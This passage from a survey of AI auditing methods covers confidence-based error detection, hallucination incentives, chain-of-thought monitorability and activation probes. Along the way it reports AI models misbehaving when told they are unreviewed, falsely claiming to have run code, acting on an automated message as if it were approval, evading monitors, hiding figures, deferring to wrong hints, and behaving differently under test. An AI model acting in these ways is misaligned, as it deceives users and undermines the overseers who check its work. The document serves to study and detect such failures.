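Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, along with five controls. Ten ways of provoking the behaviour couldn't distinguish the faulty models from the controls. After fine-tuning with 5% of the weights, every faulty model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. Kane and colleagues had chosen the seven because these models showed their planted behaviour clearly enough, which probably made the test easier.

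They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Another team had found this behaviour in a large search for unusual prompts. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With p = 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

This is encouraging evidence that the method works on faults that nobody planted, but the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to prepare examples of it. A high value of R suggests that the model has the tendency, but doesn't show what triggers it or where it came from. Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Known natural faults are also a biased sample, because they include only faults that somebody has managed to find.

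## Measurements of whether confidence reveals errors

Many of the methods that find planted faults work best when the auditor already suspects something. Even without prior suspicion, a system's own uncertainty can help. If the system tends to be less certain when it is wrong, people can check its least certain answers first, whatever caused the errors. Measuring uncertainty also takes little extra computation, because the system produces the signal while answering or when asked the same question a few times. The main weakness is that systems also make errors with complete confidence.

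### Four measures of uncertainty

The simplest measure is the probability that a language model assigns to its tokens, which Lucas and colleagues average over an answer. An auditor needs grey-box access to see these probabilities, and they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" gets a low confidence score even if it would never name another city. The measure also misses errors when the model assigns a high probability to a false statement.

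Users can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This *stated confidence* requires only black-box access, but the model generates the number as text, and it may not match the model's token probabilities. Stated confidence doesn't help reveal errors when a model reports near-certainty for almost everything.

An auditor can also ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement shows that the answers are unreliable, but the comparison would not have revealed the error if the model had given the same wrong date three times.

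*Semantic entropy* compares the meanings of repeated answers rather than their wording. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

SE = −Σ p(cᵢ) log p(cᵢ),

where p(cᵢ) is the probability of group i, which the program can estimate from the group's share of the answers. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong to the same group. If all ten sampled answers mean Paris, the entropy is 0. If five answers give one birthday, three give another and two give a third, it is about 1.03 (using natural logarithms).

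According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence did. But *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) claims only that semantic entropy detects "confabulations", which are arbitrary wrong answers. It misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. It may also raise false alarms on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a French city.

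These measures do little to explain an error. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, high semantic entropy doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and failed to use it.

### Withholding the least certain answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Its operator withholds the 200 least certain answers and has a person check them. If 70 of these are wrong and 130 are right, 30 wrong answers remain among the other 800, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. As a monitor, the uncertainty measure has a detection rate of 70% (70 of the 100 wrong answers) and a false-alarm rate of about 14% (130 of the 900 right answers).

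A *risk-coverage curve* shows the same calculation for every possible cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose that withholding another 300 answers removes 20 more of the wrong ones:

| Coverage | Risk with this measure | Risk with an uninformative measure | Risk with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
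| 80% | 3.75% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

The curve depends only on how the measure ranks the answers, whereas calibration depends on the confidence values. A model that reports 90% confidence in all 1,000 answers is as well calibrated, and as unhelpful, as the program that gave every Mount Sinai patient a 34% chance of pneumonia. If it instead reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it is badly overconfident about its errors, but the operator can remove all of them by rejecting answers below 99%.

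An operator with some labelled answers can correct badly calibrated confidence scores, but if every answer has the same score, no adjustment to the scores can rank them. Calibration is still useful for choosing a cut-off in advance. An operator who wants to withhold every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong needs to know how often answers scored at 95% are correct.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

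A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, argue that common methods encourage this both in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and in later testing, when developers score its answers.

They compare producing valid statements with the task of telling valid statements from errors. If a model can't tell them apart, it will also produce errors. Their theorem says that

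error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. The last two terms are small for facts like birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of language.

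Developers then train the model further and compare it with others on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, may give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for an answer that contains a hallucination.

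They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p > t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering with 80% confidence loses 1 point on average, and answering with 95% confidence gains 0.5. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

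The argument convincingly explains the incentives, but Kalai and colleagues don't train models under both scoring rules, so they don't show how much hallucination the new rule would prevent. Better scoring also can't help a model that has no internal sign of which answers are wrong. Auditors can still use the proposal to test a model by raising the confidence threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9. The model should then answer fewer questions and make fewer errors among those it answers.

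### Calibration of current models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scoring 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester, although a single tester is a weak baseline. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved the score, but newer models weren't always better calibrated. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, an auditor can't tell from it alone how well a model's confidence identifies its errors.

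Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. An operator who withheld answers below a fixed confidence level would therefore withhold more correct answers than necessary.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration on proof tasks. It groups answers by confidence and calculates the *expected calibration error*,

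ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n answers belong to group b. The errors were 0.12 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the study judged none of the models well calibrated. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an error of 0.27, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration.

A model's average error can hide a large error among its most confident answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same overall error, but among answers with the highest confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. People are most likely to accept these answers without checking, so an auditor should report their error separately.

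In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), stated confidence was almost useless for separating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's right and wrong answers. The study has a "clean" and a "buried" condition. In the buried condition, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| 80–89% | 3 | 86% | 33% |
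| 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

These percentages imply 26 wrong answers, 22 of them with at least 90% confidence. Withholding every answer below 90% confidence would remove only four errors and reduce the error rate from 21% to 19%. Small differences in confidence within the top group might better separate right answers from wrong ones, but the table doesn't show them. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried condition.

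Confidence can still be somewhat informative on very hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its stated chances separated the conjectures it resolved from the others with an AUC of 0.714. This may underestimate the signal, because the model had already left out the conjectures it rated least promising.

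### Errors that models repeat

Averages also don't show how often models repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every sample. It tests for this by comparing the model's most probable answer with 15 random samples. Semantic entropy is 0 for these errors, as it is for a correct answer that the model always gives.

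*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on questions from the SQuAD dataset. For about 12% of its hallucinations, the model gave exactly the same output in all ten runs. A monitor that flags only answers that differ between runs can therefore detect at most about 88% of the model's hallucinations in this test.

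Repetition is much more common among confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted when the model answered ten more times. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, the AUC for separating correct answers from hallucinations was:

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |
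| Entropy of the final layer's token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement was hardly better than chance. Entropy worked better because it includes the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. Even when the top token has a probability of 0.95, the remaining 0.05 may all belong to one alternative or be spread over many. An AUC of 0.732 still leaves many errors undetected, and calculating this entropy requires more than black-box access. These models are small, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

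Developers can try to make errors easier to detect by changing the model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training on varied answers with the same meaning, so that a model varies its answers more when it is uncertain. This could help semantic entropy detect more hallucinations, but the auditor would have to check that the modified model doesn't make more errors than the original.

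### Confidence when conditions change

A confidence measure that works on familiar data may fail elsewhere. Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks, for example, lost their calibration at a hospital with a different disease rate. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using images, text and advertising data. As they increased the distribution shift, for example by corrupting images more heavily, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't predict good calibration after the shift. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best in most tests.

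In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that some of the newest and most accurate image models were also among the best calibrated, and that distribution shift harmed their calibration less. Model size and the amount of pretraining didn't fully explain the improvement, so a developer can't assume that a larger model's confidence will be a better guide to its errors.

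Further training can also change a language model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* provides weaker evidence. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers, accuracy was 82.9% in the clean condition and 81.4% in the buried one, and average confidence barely changed. With about 120 answers in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

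Confidence may reveal errors somewhat better in models that resist deliberate alterations to their inputs. *Adversarial training* teaches a network to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues reported in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) that networks trained this way were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unaltered images. Their confidence still can't be relied on to reveal errors during an attack, since Tramèr proved that detecting altered inputs robustly is nearly as hard as classifying them robustly.

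Adversarial training also affects explanations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected a network's loss. The maps of ordinary networks looked mostly like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people recognise. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju attributed the clearer maps to robustness against changes that make an image unlike real images. They also found that too much robustness can harm accuracy and make the maps less clear.

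A network with clear maps can still depend on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker. Adversarial training usually protects against small changes to the pixels, but the marker is a large, visible object, so a network could resist every small change and still rely on it.

### Systematic and inconsistent failures

How useful repeated answers are depends on whether a system fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to act without any consistent goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

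error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much that behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every failure is the same and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from inconsistency.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues ran each model 30 times and recorded which tests its code passed. If a share y of the runs pass a test, the error is 1 − y, bias² is (1 − y)² and variance is y(1 − y):

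| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate, which is the chance that another run will succeed after one has failed. For the two tests together, it is 0.16/1.20, or 13%, because most of the error comes from the test that always fails.

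The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Besides programming, the models answered questions about science, general knowledge and their own safety-related behaviour, usually at least 30 times each. Hägele and colleagues present error-incoherence as curves rather than one overall percentage, and its level varies between models and tasks. In all the settings, it rose with reasoning length or the number of actions. When they split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, the half with longer reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

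The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

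Averaging repeated answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, and the variance was inversely proportional to the group size. If answers have a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging eight of them reduces the variance to 0.02 and leaves the bias unchanged.

From these results they concluded that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure gives little indication of whether a capable system is dangerous. It describes the composition of a model's error, not its size, so a model with a tiny error can count as almost completely incoherent, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent.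 RobertM also argued that the paper overstated the trend with model size, since incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments.

In their replies, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing term. The later paper uses "error-incoherence", though the conference abstract still uses "incoherence". They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and they revised their summary of the study, which now describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They maintained that the effect of longer reasoning is extremely robust.

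One commenter called that effect trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes. But error-incoherence for a single test equals its pass rate, so it would fall if harder tasks simply lowered every test's pass rate by the same amount. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes the stronger objection that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. If so, the experiment measures a property of the questions rather than the models. This objection matters less to an auditor who only wants to know when repeated runs are likely to disagree.

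The measure also requires a known correct answer. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) warns about systems whose answers stay consistent but gradually drift away from reality. Kinne, who founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, argues that splitting error into bias and variance can't reveal it. That is true if the auditor relies on old labels or only checks whether answers agree, but if the auditor keeps collecting up-to-date correct answers, the drift will show up as growing bias.

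Errors from variance are relatively easy to detect by repeating the question. If code passes a test in 80% of runs, then after one failure, the next two runs will both fail only 4% of the time. But these errors are hard to explain, because an investigator who repeats the task will often see it succeed. Errors from bias look the same in every run, so auditors can't detect them by checking whether answers agree, and need labelled cases or an independent source. Once found, an error from bias is easier to investigate because it recurs under the same conditions.

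*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to investigate failures on long tasks. The auditor repeats a failed task but restates the important information just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. If it still fails, the auditor explicitly offers it the chance to ask for more information, to test whether it failed because it hadn't looked. The post predicts that these two changes would fix most failures, but reports no test of this. Because some failures vary by chance, the auditor would have to run both the original and the changed task many times. If the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment, the auditor would have to do those runs in a copy of the original environment.

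## Measurements of whether reasoning and internal activity reveal failures

A model's written reasoning sometimes exposes errors that repeating the question doesn't, because the model makes them every time. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems along with a wrong hint from the user. On one problem, Llama 3.3 70B correctly worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 and then answered 50, explaining that this matched the user's suggestion. Someone who saw only the answer would suspect an arithmetic mistake rather than deference to the user.

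### Why written reasoning helps and where it misleads

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Reading it can help auditors distinguish failures that look identical from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the results. In some runs Astra asked the user for permission to act, received only an automated message and went ahead anyway. An auditor who sees only these actions can't tell whether the model mistook the message for a person's approval. In some cases the model's reasoning described the message as automated, which showed that it had not made this mistake.

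Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, incomplete or unreadable. A model might diagnose a patient partly because of her sex but write only about her blood tests. It might reason mostly internally and write down almost nothing. Or it might switch to a language that the auditor can't read.

Faithfulness is difficult to measure directly because nobody can fully translate a model's internal computation into steps of reasoning. Many researchers therefore measure monitorability, or how well properties of the model's behaviour can be predicted from the information available to a monitor. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a better monitor can raise it.

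### A score for detection and false alarms

OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
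- *Process tests* use problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took, such as which theorem it applied.
- *Outcome-property tests* ask about something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

OpenAI compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. It combines their detection and false-alarm rates in a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) writes as a simple product:

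g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. Let p₁ be the share of answers that match the hint when the model sees it, and let p₀ be the share that match when it doesn't. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, explain that the hint must have influenced at least a share

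R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the matching answers. This assumes that the hint doesn't make the model more likely to reach the same answer for other reasons. The detection rate is then the share of matching answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1.

For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report that uses these tests, collects 30 answers with each intervention and 30 without. Suppose 24 of the 30 answers given with a hint match it, and 6 of the 30 given without the hint do. Then R = (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so the hint influenced at least 18 of the 24 answers. If the monitor flags 9 of the 24, or 37.5%, its detection rate is 0.375/0.75 = 50%.

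To account for false alarms, the score in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses the geometric mean of two rates at which the monitor correctly leaves answers unflagged. If these rates are 95% and 85%, their geometric mean is about 90%, and g-mean² is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

With only 30 answers per condition, a hint can appear to have an effect by chance. The Beam report therefore uses some of the answers to select problems where the hint matters and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same answers for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect.

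A single score omits information an auditor needs. A monitor that catches 90% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate scores 0.855, the same as one that catches every failure with a 14.5% false-alarm rate. If 0.1% of outputs are failures, the first monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 outputs and the second about 14,500.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count false alarms in intervention tests. Bürger and colleagues leave them out, because a hint may have influenced answers that the test treats as unaffected. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the MonitorBench score, which also counts only detection. Ignoring false alarms avoids unreliable labels, but a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score, so such scores aren't comparable with g-mean².

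### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a measure that takes fewer resources. A language model grades the reasoning behind an answer on two scales from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the user can read and follow the reasoning without help. *Coverage* is whether the reasoning contains every step the user would need to reach that answer. Dividing each grade by 4 gives a percentage.

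The grader's instructions include several examples about a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The model's final answer is always 5, which is correct:

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and shows the full calculation | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, although the question is in English | 0 | 4 |
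| Shows the calculation without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Shows the full calculation, then rejects it for a made-up rule that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks even though the reasoning ends with a different answer from the one the model gave. Emmons and colleagues chose this scoring because they want to know whether the necessary reasoning is there for a person to read. A high score therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer.

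To check the grader, the team damaged good reasoning by removing steps or rewriting it in an invented language, and the scores fell as expected. They then graded five models on difficult questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and, separately, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Legibility, graded by Pro | Legibility, graded by Flash | Coverage, graded by Pro | Coverage, graded by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
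| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

The two graders rank the models similarly, and neither seems to favour its own reasoning much. But Qwen3's legibility score is 2.7 points below perfect with one grader and 6.4 points below with the other, so small differences between models may depend on the grader.

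Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers, because a model that can't solve a problem often writes confused reasoning. This makes sense if the worry is that a capable model might succeed at something harmful without leaving a readable trace. But it excludes the reasoning behind wrong answers, which a hospital investigating a missed diagnosis would most want to read.

### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

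The near-perfect scores describe models from 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the details. Longer reasoning generally led to higher g-mean² scores, and monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, the two models compared as follows:

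| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence that a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. In three of the tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long passages of similar length. Astra also depends less on written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented models from using it, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

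The length of the reasoning doesn't fully explain Astra's lower scores. In one test about health questions and another about destructive actions, Astra scored lower even when its reasoning was long. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning read as if the model had reached them independently, so a monitor may find nothing wrong with it.

OpenAI also read individual cases and found that some of the score differences were misleading. On one programming test, Astra scored higher for actions because the monitor wrongly suspected GPT-5.6 Sol. Another difference depended on only two missed cases. In a third test, both models hid confidential figures in their work, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. A higher monitorability score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more open about what it is doing.

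The decline also affects how to read OpenAI's evidence about Astra's behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious problems with Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor's detection rate were only half as high for Astra as for Sol, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that monitors can usually recognise these without seeing the model's reasoning. It is harder to rule out for subtle failures such as deliberately poor work, where the model's actions can look just like an honest mistake.

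These results concern ordinary conditions. In tests that instructed the models to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required it to write down. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested 12 models on a related ability, following instructions about how to write their reasoning. The relationship between this ability and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test, so auditors can't use one as a substitute for the other.

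### Necessary reasoning that omits an influence

Emmons and colleagues chose difficult questions because a model that needs written reasoning to find an answer can't simply have invented the reasoning afterwards. They expected such reasoning to be monitorable, but Bürger and colleagues found that it can still omit something important.

One study tested four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. It counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

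A model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes reliably monitorable only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the specific thing the monitor is meant to detect. This would explain why earlier experiments on difficult tasks found almost perfect monitorability, but it is still a hypothesis.

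Sex can be a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, so these answers aren't necessarily failures. But an auditor who read only the reasoning wouldn't know that sex had mattered. Comparing the model's answers with and without the attribute reveals its influence, much as swapping the marker did in the X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues. This comparison shows how often an attribute matters across many answers, but can't establish whether the attribute affected a particular patient's diagnosis.

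### Checking reasoning without the right answer

A monitor can also look for contradictions, such as a calculation that ends in 45 followed by an answer of 50. In RAudit, which Chang and Geng published in January 2026, a language model that isn't given the right answer checks whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. The original model then receives the criticism and gets another chance to answer. Chang and Geng tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 arithmetic problems with wrong hints and 1,000 questions about cause and effect.

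On the arithmetic problems, the hints reduced accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, and a firmly worded audit recovered 2.6 to 6.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.2% to 90.2% with the hints, then rose to 96.6% after the audit. In the example where it answered 50, though, the auditor pointed out the contradiction and also told the model not to prioritise outside hints, so some of the improvement may have come from that advice rather than from checking the reasoning. The audit's wording also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 98.0% after a firm audit but only 94.4% after a polite one, slightly worse than with no audit.

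The questions about cause and effect were harder. Many involved *confounding*, where a third factor explains why two things occur together. The auditor detected 77% to 91% of the models' errors, but the models failed to correct about half of the errors it detected. They also abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers. The detection rate is hard to interpret without the auditor's false-alarm rate, which can't be read from the share of correct answers abandoned because a model can ignore unjustified criticism.

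The auditor was better at noticing errors than at explaining them. When it identified an error as confounding, it was right 86% of the time. That figure was 33% for selection bias, where the people or cases studied aren't representative, and 15% for feedback loops. Chang and Geng think wrong diagnoses partly explain why the models failed to correct their errors, since a model can't easily repair an argument if the auditor has misidentified the flaw.

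Results also depended on the strength of the judge. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the more capable GPT-5.2 assess identical responses. With GPT-4o as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers after criticism, and the audit produced a net gain of 30 correct answers. With GPT-5.2, the rate was 33.3% and the audit produced a net loss of 11. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the stronger judge lowered the rate from 23.4% to 12.7%. An auditor who relies on one judge may therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's failures, and should check a sample of the judge's assessments against known answers.

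In 51 cases, all five models failed to recover under every form of criticism. Chang and Geng describe the reasoning in these cases as well structured but consistently biased. For example, a model might cite historical trends, which show only a correlation, as proof that a policy would work. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning can't reveal a mistake that was in the reasoning from the start.

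The list of 51 cases only partly supports this description. In 17 the main problem was confounding, and in 16 the models treated correlations as evidence about the effects of an intervention. But 8 cases contained no reasoning, and in at least two others the verdict was correct and the model had only failed to name the confounding factor. The cases therefore don't measure how often audits miss reasoning that is coherent but biased. Audits can still miss such reasoning, and checks for agreement between repeated answers have the same limit.

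### Probes that read internal activity

When the written reasoning is empty or leaves something out, an auditor with white-box access can examine the model's *activations*, the numbers that it calculates while processing an input. The simplest tool is a probe, such as a classifier that calculates

P(failure) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples that they have already labelled as failures or acceptable outputs. The probe can then check every new output at very little cost.

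Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it works best on failures that resemble known ones. It can also learn a shortcut. If most of the labelled lies concern money and most of the honest answers concern sport, the probe may detect the topic rather than dishonesty, just as the pneumonia network detected the hospital.

A fair test would use natural failures from a different setting and compare the probe with a monitor that reads the output, at the same false-alarm rate. If each catches 60% of the failures, the probe adds nothing when both catch the same ones, but using both could be well worthwhile if the probe catches many failures the monitor misses. OpenAI is investigating activation-based monitors as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning.

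### Turning internal activity into words

Other methods translate activations into words, so an auditor doesn't need labelled examples of failures. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces one called the Jacobian lens. It is based on the idea that some internal activity represents things a model is ready to put into words, even if they never appear in its output.

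A language model processes each token in a series of layers. A small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts, at the current position and all later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the activity at the earlier layer and h_final is the activity at the last one. They average because a single text would also reflect how the model happens to use an idea in that context. To read the activity at the earlier layer, they calculate

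scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activity into word scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activity tends to make the model output, now or later.

Some of the examples concern problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 encountered in its input. When it read faulty code, the lens showed words related to the bug. When it read suspicious search results, the lens indicated a *prompt injection*, which is text that someone has written to make a model follow their instructions. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model's activity represented the situation as a test. Removing that activity sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the test had not otherwise revealed. An auditor who saw only the original, harmless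 output could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model would behave in use. (The lens also found traces of planted misbehaviour in two other models.)

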